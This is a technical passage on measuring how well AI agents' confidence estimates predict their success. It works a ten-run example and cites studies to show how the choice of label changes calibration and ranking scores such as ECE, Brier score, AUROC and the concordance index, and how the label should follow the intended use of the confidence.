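For Comet, the complete-success rate and the mean checkpoint fraction differ by 0.673, so every estimator has an ECE of at least 0.33 under one of them. In Rupawalla's banking tasks, Gemini's mean reward without further instructions was 0.513 and its full-pass rate was 0.385. These labels conflict much less, because an estimator with an average confidence of 0.45 could in principle stay within about 0.06 of both. The same calculation works for any benchmark that reports a mean score and a success rate, even if the agent was never asked for its confidence.

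The direction of the change is predictable when one label is stricter than another, meaning that it never gives a run a higher value. Complete success is stricter than the completion score and than every lower pass mark. A stricter label lowers each group's mean label or leaves it unchanged, so the estimator looks more overconfident or less underconfident. Its ECE can rise or fall, since an estimator that was underconfident may now be about right. A pass mark of 0.8 is neither stricter nor looser than the completion score, because it raises a score of 0.8 to 1 but lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.

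Grading errors shift the mean label too, but the shifts described here occur with a perfect grader.

### What the Brier score adds together

If all the runs in a group have the same confidence c, the Brier score splits into two parts, whether the labels are fractional or not:

Brier score = Σ w × (c − ȳ)² + Σ w × (variance of the labels in the group)

For a group of runs with the same confidence c and mean label ȳ, each run's error c − y equals (c − ȳ) + (ȳ − y). Averaging the squared errors over the group removes the cross term, because the differences ȳ − y sum to zero. The first remaining term, (c − ȳ)², measures miscalibration with a squared gap, where ECE uses an absolute one. The second is the variance of the labels within the group, which stays the same if the group's confidence changes.

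Spread can raise the Brier score even when the estimator is not at fault. If the steady agent and the all-or-nothing agent both report 0.8 before each run, both are perfectly calibrated against the completion score. The steady agent's Brier score is 0, but the all-or-nothing agent's is 0.16 because its results vary in a way that nobody could have predicted before the run.

But spread can also show that an estimator groups together runs it could have separated. The Murphy decomposition, a longer form of the same sum that forecasters often use, expresses the spread as the overall variance of the labels minus a term called resolution. Resolution is high when the groups' mean labels differ widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this decomposition to 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, so the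 overall variance of the labels is 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a higher ECE than stated confidence, but it had twice the resolution (0.064 against about 0.032) and the lowest Brier score of the three estimators compared (0.147). Stated confidence had a low ECE because its values were close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations tested, it never exceeded 0.50 after calibration.

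### Ten runs under three labels

The following example has ten runs of a five-requirement task and two estimators. Estimator A's confidence follows the amount of work done. Estimator B gives 0.6 to the two runs that finished everything and 0.2 to the other eight.

| Run | Completion score | Complete success | Pass mark 0.8 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
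| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

For ECE, runs with equal confidence form a group. Under complete success, A has three runs at 0.9 with a mean label of 1/3, three at 0.7 with a mean label of 1/3, and four lower ones that all failed. Its ECE is

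(3 × 0.567 + 3 × 0.367 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.42

The other values follow in the same way, and lower is better throughout.

| Label | Brier, A | Brier, B | ECE, A | ECE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0.330 | 0.064 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Pass mark 0.8 | 0.130 | 0.244 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Completion score | 0.018 | 0.180 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The runs and confidence estimates are the same in every row, but B is clearly better under complete success and A under the completion score. At the pass mark of 0.8, A's Brier score is about half of B's, while its ECE is only slightly lower.

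The averages account for much of this. A's mean confidence is 0.42 above the mean label under complete success, 0.12 above it at the pass mark and equal to it under the completion score. If the pass mark were 0.6, which seven runs clear, A's mean confidence would be 0.08 too low. B's mean confidence is 0.08 too high under complete success, but 0.22 too low at the pass mark and 0.34 too low under the completion score. Someone who saw only the first row would advise B's developer to lower B's estimates, while someone who saw only the last row would advise raising them.

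B's ECE under complete success is three times the gap between its averages, because its errors run in both directions. It gives 0.6 to runs that certainly succeeded and 0.2 to runs that certainly failed. Splitting the Brier scores shows that this is B's only problem under that label:

| Label | A, miscalibration | A, spread | B, miscalibration | B, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0.197 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0 |
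| Pass mark 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.188 |
| Completion score | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.064 |

At the pass mark of 0.8, B has slightly less miscalibration than A but a higher ECE. Miscalibration squares the gaps between confidence and pass rate, while ECE uses their absolute values, so the large gap from A's two failed runs at 0.5 counts for more in miscalibration. B has a worse Brier score than A because its group at 0.2 now mixes three passes with five failures.

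The formula for how a grading error shifts the difference between two Brier scores also applies to a deliberate change of label. A more lenient label therefore helps whichever estimator was more confident on the runs that gain credit. Switching from complete success to the completion score gives credit to the seven unfinished runs that met some requirements, and A was more confident than B on all seven. The switch changes A's Brier score minus B's by −0.428, so A goes from 0.266 worse than B to 0.162 better.

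*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* provides a weaker example from real data. It compares several confidence estimators on biographies written by Mistral 7B. One asks the model whether each claim is true, with the context in view, and another uses the share of further answers that support the claim. When the labels marked single claims as true or false, the share of supporting answers did far better than asking the model, with an ECE of 0.137 against 0.248 and a Brier score of 0.190 against 0.260. When the label was the share of true claims in each biography, asking the model did marginally better, with an ECE of 0.083 against 0.085 and a Brier score of 0.034 against 0.038. Those differences are too small to show that the order reversed, but the large advantage on single claims had disappeared.

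### Why a Brier score of 0.05 can be good or bad

In the ten-run example, A scores 0.018 when the label is the completion score and 0.330 when the label is complete success. Because these labels vary by different amounts, the two scores don't show that A is eighteen times better at predicting the completion score than complete success.

A useful yardstick is the constant estimator that reports the mean label m. It has no miscalibration, so its Brier score is the variance of the labels. For labels of 0 and 1 this is m(1 − m), which is at most 0.25 and close to zero when success is very rare or very common. Fractional labels vary less. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the mean of y² is at most m, and

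variance = mean of y² − m² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

with equality only if every label is 0 or 1. In the example, the constant scores 0.16 for complete success, 0.25 for the pass mark and 0.10 for the completion score.

The size of the Brier score can change even when the evaluator uses exactly the same judgements. Suppose the evaluator compares a run's confidence c with each of its five requirements in turn, labelled 1 or 0, and averages the squared errors. With a completion score of s, the result is

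(c − s)² + s(1 − s)

The extra term depends on the run but not on the confidence. In the example it averages 0.136, so A's Brier score rises from 0.018 to 0.154 and B's from 0.180 to 0.316. The difference between them stays at 0.162. Neither ECE changes, because each group's mean label stays the same.

Dividing the estimator's Brier score by the constant's removes part of this effect. In *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024) subtract this ratio from 1 to get a skill score. An estimator that matches the constant scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The paper notes that the German weather service treats a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. For fractional labels, the divisor is the variance of the labels, which is generally smaller than m(1 − m).

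| Label | Brier score of the constant | Skill, A | Skill, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success | 0.160 | −1.06 | 0.60 |
| Pass mark 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Completion score | 0.100 | 0.82 | −0.81 |

B's Brier score of 0.244 at the pass mark turns out to be about what the constant would get.

Virk and colleagues scored machine-written code summaries by their similarity to developers' own summaries. They used a strict and a lenient cut-off, each on a different similarity measure, and rescaled the confidence estimates separately for each. For CodeLlama-70b's summaries of Java code, 6% passed the strict test and 25% the lenient one. The Brier scores were 0.04 and 0.17, but always predicting the pass rate would have scored about 0.06 and 0.19, so most of the strict label's apparent advantage came from the rarity of passes. The skill score was still higher under the strict label, at 0.22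 compared with 0.08. Virk and colleagues attribute this to the rescaled estimates picking out some of the few good summaries, but caution that a low success rate can itself produce a high skill score. Almost none of GPT-3.5's summaries of Python code passed the strict test, and the Brier score rounded to a perfect 0.00 even though the skill score was zero.

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) provides a cleaner comparison because it applies both labels to the same outputs. GPT-3.5 filled in a missing line in 1,988 functions from real Python projects. About 33% of the completions passed the project's tests, and 24% matched the original line exactly. Roughly half of the passing completions differed from the original line. About 7% of the exact matches failed, according to the study because some tests depend on things like network conditions.

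The estimator was the product of the token probabilities, rescaled separately for each label. Its ECE was 0.03 under both labels, so ECE alone would not have revealed a difference, but its Brier score was 0.21 for passing the tests and 0.11 for an exact match. The constant would have scored 0.22 and 0.18, and that gap of 0.04 explains less than half of the estimator's gap of 0.10. The skill scores of 0.07 and 0.38 suggest that the rest arose because the estimator predicted exact matches better. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write a particular line, so it is not surprising that they predict a match with an existing line better than they predict working code.

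Skill scores make the sizes easier to read, but scores for different labels still measure different things. For A, the skill is 0.82 for completion and −1.06 for complete success, and averaging the two would describe neither.

### Recalibration fitted to another label

Recalibration can remove the miscalibration part of the Brier score but not the spread. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves a general version of this. The *CalArena* (2026) benchmark ranks recalibration methods by how much they improve the Brier score.

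Any such improvement is for one particular label. Suppose an evaluator recalibrates A to complete success by replacing each confidence with the success rate of its group. The values 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1/3, and the rest become 0. On the same ten runs, the ECE under complete success falls from 0.42 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.330 to 0.133. Now the evaluator scores the new values against the completion score:

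| A, scored against the completion score | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| Recalibrated to complete success | 0.42 | 0.217 |

The ECE of 0.42 equals the difference between the two mean labels, 0.62 and 0.20. If an estimator is perfectly calibrated for one label, its confidence in each group equals that label's mean, so its ECE under another label is the average distance between the two labels' group means. When one label is stricter, its mean is never higher in any group, so this average equals the difference between the overall means. An estimator perfectly calibrated to Comet's rate of complete success would have an ECE of 0.67 against Comet's checkpoint fraction, regardless of the recalibration method.

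Recalibrating again from the new values would correct the average but could not separate runs that the first recalibration merged. That first step merged the runs at 0.9 and 0.7, although their mean completion scores differed, and it also merged the runs at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The best Brier score attainable from the new values against the completion score is 0.031, compared with 0.013 from the original estimates. It is safer to keep the original estimates and fit a separate recalibration for each label.

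Published recalibrated estimators have the same restriction. Zhang and colleagues trained their predictor on yes-or-no verdicts on the agent's final answer, so its low calibration error is weak evidence of how well it would predict partial credit. Refitting it requires runs labelled with partial credit. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, a two-parameter rescaling sometimes needed more than 64 labelled examples before it helped, and it kept improving as the number of examples grew into the hundreds.

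That study also applied a rescaling fitted on one task to other tasks. The label was always whether the code passed the tests, but the success rates differed. A rescaling fitted to GPT-3.5's line completions, which had a 33% success rate, fit poorly on two sets of function-writing tasks, where the model succeeded 65% and 72% of the time. Average ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54, and average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. When a rescaling was transferred between the two function-writing sets, which had similar success rates, skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12, though this comparison used a different estimator.

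Even when two tasks have similar success rates, calibration may not transfer safely from one to the other. When the label changes on a fixed set of runs, the confidences stay the same, and the evaluator can work out from the difference in mean labels how large the error must be. When the task changes, the confidences change too. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the recalibration of models that judge other models' answers, therefore tracks both the accuracy and the mean recalibrated score in each domain. If both rise by 0.3, the averages still agree. If accuracy stays the same but the mean score falls by 0.3, the ECE is at least 0.3 despite there being no accuracy gap. The paper also notes that calibration can be excellent or poor when the ranking is preserved, so a good AUROC on the new task cannot show that the probabilities carried over.

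### Comparing models that achieve different amounts

The mean label also changes when the evaluator keeps the same label but switches to a more capable model. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes stronger models look better calibrated than they are. Suppose two models report 0.9 on every question, but one succeeds on 50% of questions and the other on 80%. The first has an ECE of 0.4 and a Brier score of 0.41. The second has an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.17, which are better only because it succeeds more often.

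The study compares pairs of models, such as a small and a large one from the same family, after matching them on results. One method keeps only the questions on which both models got the same result. Another keeps all the questions but reweights one model's answers until its mix of results equals the other's. A third has both models judge the same pool of answers. In 265 of 720 comparisons with right-or-wrong labels, the model with the better raw score scored worse than the other after matching. In 122 of those 265, the reversal also held in at least 95% of random resamples of the questions.

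In a smaller experiment with partial credit, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B each attempted 500 programming problems from APPS and 500 prompts from IF-multi, which contain three to five checkable instructions each. The label was the share of official tests passed for APPS and the share of instructions followed for IF-multi. The researchers asked each model to predict that share, so the claim and the label measured the same quantity. The table shows the larger model's error minus the smaller model's, in hundredths, so a negative number means the larger model had the lower error.

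| Data and measure | Raw | Same score on each prompt | Reweighted to the same mix of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-multi, Brier score | −6.0 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| IF-multi, ECE | −5.8 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| APPS, Brier score | −6.3 | +6.7 | +9.8 |
| APPS, ECE | −8.0 | +5.9 | +8.5 |

The larger model had better raw scores on both datasets, but matching reversed every comparison. It had also done much better work, with mean labels of 0.55 against 0.44 on IF-multi and 0.53 against 0.32 on APPS. If both models were overconfident in every group, ECE equals mean confidence minus mean label, and the APPS figures imply that the larger model's mean confidence was about 13 points higher and its mean label about 21 points higher. Its raw lead came from the extra work it completed. Once matching removed that advantage, its higher confidence made its scores worse than the smaller model's.

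This experiment compares models under one label, so it does not show what happens when an evaluator changes the label for a single model. But the mechanism is the same, because in both cases the mean label changes and the confidences do not change with it.

Matching selects or reweights runs by their outcome, which can make calibrated estimates look miscalibrated, so it is debatable whether the matched result is fairer. Suppose one model always reports 0.9 and succeeds 90% of the time, while another always reports 0.5 and succeeds 50% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting the first model's runs to a 50% success rate raises its ECE from 0 to 0.4, so the second model, whose ECE is still 0, appears far better. The matched comparison shows how confident each model is when the results are equal, which helps in studying self-assessment apart from ability. But the 0.4 would mislead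 someone deciding whether to believe the first model's 0.9 on its own work.

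## How the label changes discrimination scores

AUROC changes with the label because it compares the confidences of runs that passed with those of runs that failed, and the pass mark determines which runs are in each group. ECE and the Brier score change largely because the mean label changes, which does not by itself affect AUROC. If the success rate falls from 50% to 20% but successful and failed runs each keep the same mix of confidences, AUROC stays the same.

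### One AUROC for each pass mark

In the ten-run example from the preceding section, estimator A's confidence follows the amount of work done, while estimator B separates the two complete runs from the other eight. Under complete success, two runs pass and eight fail, which makes 16 pairs. The first complete run, which A scored 0.9, outranks six failed runs and ties with two, for 7 points. The second, which A scored 0.7, outranks four, ties with two and ranks below two, for 5 points. A's AUROC is therefore 12/16 = 0.75. The table gives the result at every pass mark.

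| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Pairs | AUROC, A | AUROC, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 21 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

A does poorly at separating complete runs from near misses, which scored 0.8. Six of the 16 pairs at the top pass mark compare the two, and A earns only 2.5 points on them, less than guessing would. It earns 9.5 points on the other ten. When the pass mark drops to 0.8, the near misses also pass, so 15 pairs of a near miss and a worse run replace those six. A earns 14.5 points on the new pairs. B gives every unfinished run the same confidence, so below the top pass mark it ranks only the two complete runs above the failures.

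The 2026 paper *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, which tests ways of predicting agents' success on τ²-bench, calls AUROC "threshold-independent". AUROC needs no cut-off on confidence, such as a rule that anything above 0.7 counts as a predicted success, but it does depend on the pass mark that produces the label.

### The concordance index and its ties

The concordance index needs no pass mark because it uses every pair of runs with unequal scores. The ten runs form 45 pairs, five of which have equal scores. Of the remaining 40, A ranks 32 correctly and 2 wrongly, and ties on 6. Counting each tie as half, its concordance index is (32 + 3)/40 = 0.875. B ranks 16 correctly and ties on 24, so its index is (16 + 12)/40 = 0.70. If the label has only two values, the concordance index equals AUROC.

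The result depends heavily on how the evaluator treats ties in confidence:

| Treatment of ties | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Half credit | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| No credit | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tied pairs left out | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Leaving out tied pairs makes B look perfect because it ignores every pair that B failed to separate. Half credit for a tied pair equals the average score from breaking the tie at random. Agents often repeat the same few confidence values, so evaluators should state how they score ties and report how many pairs were tied.

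### Averaging over all pass marks

Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, propose a different summary. One of their examples is a trial of patients with a chronic liver disease. The data record survival in days, but ordinary AUROC requires a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival beyond four years. They compute a result for every possible cut-off on the outcome and then average them. For the ten runs, the steps are:

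1. List the distinct completion scores. There are six, from 0 to 1, so five pass marks divide the runs into passes and failures.
2. Compute the AUROC at each pass mark.
3. Weight each AUROC by its number of pairs: 16, 25, 21, 16 and 9, which add up to 87.
4. Take the weighted average.

The result is the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA). A scores 81.5 points over the 87 comparisons, for a CPA of 0.94, and B scores 62.5, for 0.72. The weights depend only on the labels, so they are the same for every estimator tested on these runs. B's perfect AUROC at complete success has a weight of 16/87, or 18%.

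The 87 comparisons include some pairs more than once. A run that scored 1 and a run that scored 0 fall on opposite sides of all five pass marks, so this pair counts five times. A pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 counts once. So CPA is a concordance index that gives more weight to pairs that are further apart, based on the number of steps between distinct scores in the data rather than the numerical gap. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would be one step apart if no other run scored between them.

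The weighting matters most when labels are fine-grained. Gneiting and Walz simulated a predictor that has a correlation of 0.8 with a continuous outcome. Their formula gives an AUROC of 0.88 when the outcome is split at its median. With the full continuous outcome, the concordance index is 0.795 and the CPA is 0.893. The same predictor gets a lower concordance index because the finer outcome adds many pairs that are nearly equal and hard to order. An agent's concordance index could fall for the same reason if an evaluator replaced a five-item rubric with 25 checks.

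### Rank correlation

Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, here the ranks of the confidences and of the completion scores. Kendall's correlation is based on the number of correctly ranked pairs minus the number of wrongly ranked ones. With the usual corrections for ties, Spearman's correlation is 0.84 for A and 0.71 for B, and Kendall's is 0.77 and 0.63. If there are no ties at all, these measures carry the same information as the two indices:

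CPA = (Spearman + 1)/2 and concordance index = (Kendall + 1)/2

These measures assess only ranking. An ordinary linear correlation, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) uses for continuous targets, can also change when someone rescales the confidences without changing their order.

Rank correlations can mislead when the label is pass or fail. If p is the success rate and no two confidences are equal, then in a large sample

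Spearman = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3p(1 − p))

Even a perfect ranking reaches a Spearman correlation of only 0.87 at a success rate of 50%, and 0.32 at 96.5%. In Oh and colleagues' data on telecom tasks, the same token-probability estimator had similar AUROCs for GPT-4.1 (0.624) and Kimi-K2.5 (0.645), but Spearman correlations of 0.214 and 0.093. Most of the gap between the correlations arises because GPT-4.1 succeeded on about half of the tasks and Kimi-K2.5 on nearly all of them, so it doesn't mean that the estimator worked much better for GPT-4.1.

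### Accepting the most confident runs

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage when a user accepts only the runs with the highest confidence. Coverage is the share of runs accepted, and risk is the average loss among them. The loss can be 1 for any run short of complete success, or the share of work missing, which is 1 minus the completion score. The table shows both for the ten runs, averaging over random choices between tied runs.

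| Runs accepted | Share not complete, A | Share not complete, B | Work missing, A | Work missing, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

B is better under either loss for a user who accepts only two runs. For a user who accepts three to eight, A leaves less work missing than B but never has a lower share of incomplete runs.

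The prediction rejection ratio reduces the whole curve to one number. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), which studies groups of cooperating agents, defines it as the improvement over random selection divided by the improvement that a perfect ranking would achieve. Under complete success, the ratio is 0.34 for A and 1.00 for B. With the graded loss, it is 0.80 for A and 0.62 for B. Changing the label reverses the order of A and B, as it did for AUROC, so the label matters more than the choice between these two measures. Bouchard and Chauhan's results on agents' tool-use tasks are compatible with this. With one yes-or-no label, the two measures ranked the estimators almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.95.

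*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) applies graded versions of these measures (a concordance index and an error-rejection curve) to language models that grade answers, because a grade can be wrong by one mark or by several.

### Rank-calibration in question answering

The pass mark can change which confidence estimator has the highest AUROC. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer 11,322 trivia questions and scored each answer by its word overlap with a reference. They computed AUROCs for several estimators at different pass marks. An estimator based on the answer's token probabilities had a lower AUROC than the others at pass marks below 0.2, but the highest above 0.8. The results also depended heavily on the pass mark in a more open-ended task, where fewer answers scored close to 0 or 1.

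The study found no principled way to choose the pass mark and proposed a measure that doesn't need one. An estimator is rank-calibrated if higher confidence always goes with higher average quality. To measure departures from this, the evaluator computes two numbers for each answer:

- the share of answers with at least as much confidence;
- the share of answers whose confidence level has at least as high an average quality.

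If the order is right, the two shares are equal. The rank-calibration error is the average difference between them.

In the ten-run example, A's average completion scores, from its highest confidence to its lowest, are 0.87, 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0. The scores fall as confidence falls, so A's rank-calibration error is 0. B averages 1 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.53 at 0.2, so its error is also 0, although its concordance index is much lower than A's. A constant confidence also gets a perfect 0, while random confidences without ties get 0.5. A low rank-calibration error therefore shows that the order is right on average, but not that the estimator separates good work from bad.

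Recalibration that preserves the order of the estimates cannot improve this error, the concordance index or AUROC. A gave 0.9 to two near misses and 0.7 to a complete run, and no such recalibration can rank the complete run above the near misses. The 2024 study instead used histogram binning, which replaces every estimate in a range with the average quality observed in that range, so it can reorder the ranges. On the open-ended task, this cut one estimator's error from 0.177 to 0.083.

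Recalibration can also damage a ranking by merging different confidence values into one. After A is recalibrated to complete success, as in the preceding section, its AUROC at complete success stays at 0.75, but its concordance index against the completion score falls from 0.875 to 0.79.

In later question-answering studies, Santilli et al. and Ielanskyi et al. also found that the ranking of estimators depends on the grader. But their graders differed in how they judged answers as well as in the pass mark, so these studies do not isolate the effect of the pass mark.

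The evidence from agents is less direct. Oh and colleagues require that runs with a higher reward have lower uncertainty on average, which would suit graded outcomes, but their experiments use a yes-or-no reward. *AIM* (2026) uses graded outcomes to study a research agent that ranks ideas by how promising they look before testing them. Over five programming tasks, the average Spearman correlation between these ranks and the later results ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. On a sorting task, the ranking was poor at first but nearly perfect after the agent had seen more results. The agent gave only ranks, so its calibration cannot be measured. In OWE-Bench, the agents' forecasts also helped to pick better attempts, even though the forecasts were far too high.

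### Easy tasks and good attempts

An AUROC pooled over many tasks mostly compares runs of different tasks. An estimator can score well by recognizing easy tasks, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured this for language models that answered each question several times. On average, 99% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different questions. One token-based estimator ranked 80% of those pairs correctly but only 58% of the pairs from the same question. Its pooled AUROC was still 0.80 because same-question pairs made up so little of the total.

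Hathidara therefore reports separate AUROCs for agents. One compares the average confidence of different tasks, and another compares only attempts at the same task. A third compares attempts at the same step, because confidence can also be informative simply when a run is near its end.

Graded labels make it easier to compare attempts within a task. If an agent attempts a task five times and scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, labeling by complete success gives no pairs to compare because every attempt failed. Labeling by completion score gives nine. On hard tasks, graded labels may be the only way to find out whether the agent recognizes its better attempts, though they test its ability to rank partial results rather than to predict success.

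### Rare successes

A simple formula shows how unreliable AUROC becomes when few runs succeed. Suppose an estimator assigns confidences at random, without ties. With n runs, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

√((n + 1) ÷ (12 × passes × failures))

Comet fully succeeded on three of Gill and colleagues' 110 browser tasks. With only three passes, the AUROC of an estimator with no information has a standard deviation of 0.17 around 0.5, so it could easily be 0.7 or 0.3. If the pass mark were set so that half the runs passed, the standard deviation would fall to 0.06. For a concordance index based on 110 different completion scores, it would be 0.03.

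When passes are rare, the formula is close to 1/√(12 × passes), so the number of passes matters much more than the pass rate. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reached the same conclusion with simulations based on medical data, in which the event occurred in 0.92% of cases. AUROC had almost no bias with 1,000 events. The simulations varied the training data as well as the test data, so this figure is not a minimum for testing agents.

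Agent studies often have few successes or few failures. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, some combinations of model and dataset had only 10 successes or 10 failures. They warn against ranking estimators when either group has fewer than 20 runs. Even with larger groups, the 95% interval typically extended about 0.10 on each side of the AUROC.

### Credit for sorting failures

Graded measures are more stable partly because they include comparisons between unfinished runs, which may not interest the user. In the ten-run example, 24 of the 40 unequal pairs consist of two unfinished runs. A earns 23 points on these pairs and B earns 12. On the 16 pairs that include a complete run, A earns 12 points and B earns 16. A's higher concordance index therefore comes entirely from how it ranks unfinished runs against each other.

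When success is rare, most of the concordance index comes from comparing unfinished runs with each other. If Comet's 107 unfinished runs all had different scores, only 5% of the unequal pairs would include one of its three complete runs. An estimator could therefore have a concordance index close to 1 without being able to identify those three runs.

The concordance index can score a wrong estimate higher than a correct one. *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) proves this for medical predictions with a fixed time limit. In its example, all patients have the same risk of an event within the limit, but the timing of the event varies with a measured trait. The true risk gets a concordance index of 50%, while a model that wrongly assigns different risks based on the trait gets 61.9%. AUROC at the time limit does not have this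 problem, because no prediction based on the same information can have a higher expected AUROC than the true risk.

The same can happen with partly finished tasks. Suppose two kinds of run are equally common, and each has a 0.5 chance of complete success. A failed run of the first kind still scores 0.8, while a failed run of the second kind scores 0. An estimator that correctly reports a 0.5 chance of complete success for every run has a concordance index of 0.50. An estimator that wrongly reports 0.6 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second has an index of 0.60. When the label is complete success, both estimators have an AUROC of 0.5.

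## Choosing the label by how the confidence will be used

Someone who receives a confidence estimate usually has to decide whether to use the agent's work as it stands, check it first or do without it. The right label depends on which of these options are available and how much harm a bad result would do.

### Accepting work without review

Suppose a user gains 1 from unreviewed work that is complete and loses 4 from work that is not, perhaps because a faulty slide deck reaches a client. Discarding the work is worth 0. If p is the chance of complete success, accepting is worth on average

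p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

which is positive when p is above 0.8. If a failure costs λ instead of 4, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). The rule bears the name of C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970.

The threshold changes if a person can review the work. Suppose a review costs r and always ends in a complete deck, so reviewing is worth 1 − r. Accepting without review is then better only if p is above 1 − r/5, which is 0.8 for r = 1 and 0.9 for r = 0.5. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same formula and proves that a constant bias in the estimates raises the expected cost. If an agent overstates its chance of a complete deck by 0.1, a user with a threshold of 0.8 will accept runs whose true chance is 0.7 and lose an average of 0.5 on each.

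When the agent decides whether to act, the user can't see the confidence threshold it applies. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once the accuracy exceeded about 53%, while GPT-5-nano needed about 91%. Stating the costs in the prompt barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which chose the lower-cost option in 62% of cases without them and 64% with them. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 79%. A user who gets a probability can apply a threshold directly and change it when the costs change.

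*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to agents that answer questions from a hospital database. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −λ, and withholding an answer scores 0, except that refusing an unanswerable question scores 1. Delivering all of GPT-4o's answers scored 0.08 per question at λ = 1 and −1.08 at λ = 4. Using a trained predictor to withhold doubtful answers raised these scores to 0.24 and 0.02. Refusing every question would have scored 0.03, so at λ = 4 the agent was no better than refusing everything, even with the predictor.

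The label matters as much as the threshold. On 5,119 answers from an earlier stage of the study, 34.6% matched the reference exactly (the strict label), and 59.9% were correct according to a model that accepted equivalent results, such as 90 for 90.0 (the lenient label). At λ = 1, delivering all these answers would gain 0.20 per answer under the lenient label and lose 0.31 under the strict one. A clinician who reads the number would want the lenient label, but a program that rejects an unexpected format might need the strict one.

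### The same deck with a person to finish it

The user's decision can change if someone is available to finish the work. Suppose an agent believes there is a 0.6 chance that its deck meets all five requirements and a 0.4 chance that it meets only four. Accepting the deck unreviewed is worth 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, so the user should not send it as is.

Now suppose a person can finish the deck. As in the earlier pass-mark example, making a deck from scratch takes 60 minutes, checking one takes 10, and fixing each unmet requirement takes 20. Finishing this deck takes 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18 minutes on average, which saves 42 minutes. The table compares it with a second deck, which has a 0.85 chance of being complete and, if it isn't, is so bad that the person starts again.

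| Quantity | First deck | Second deck |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of complete success | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Expected completion score | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Average value if accepted unreviewed | −1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average minutes for a person to finish | 18 | 19 |

The second deck is better for a user who will not review it, and the first is slightly better for a user who will. A user who applied the 0.8 threshold to the expected completion score would send both decks and lose an average of 1 on the first.

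A reviewer who wants to save time needs a label in minutes, which an evaluator can calculate from the requirements met and the repair times. The completion score isn't quite right for this reviewer either, because repair time doesn't always rise in proportion to the missing work. If it did, the second deck would take 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 25 minutes to finish. It takes only 19 because the reviewer would remake the deck in 60 minutes rather than spend 100 repairing it.

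### Three kinds of partial result

Partial work may be useful on its own. If an agent corrects nine of ten customer records, those nine are right whether or not anyone corrects the tenth. Other work is useless until someone finishes it, such as a program that does not compile because only nine of its ten parts are written. Partial work can also leave things worse than if the agent had never started. If an agent moves nine of ten tables to a new database and then stops, the website that depends on them may not work with either database.

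The table gives each result several labels, on the assumption that the broken website costs its owner four times what a completed move would have been worth.

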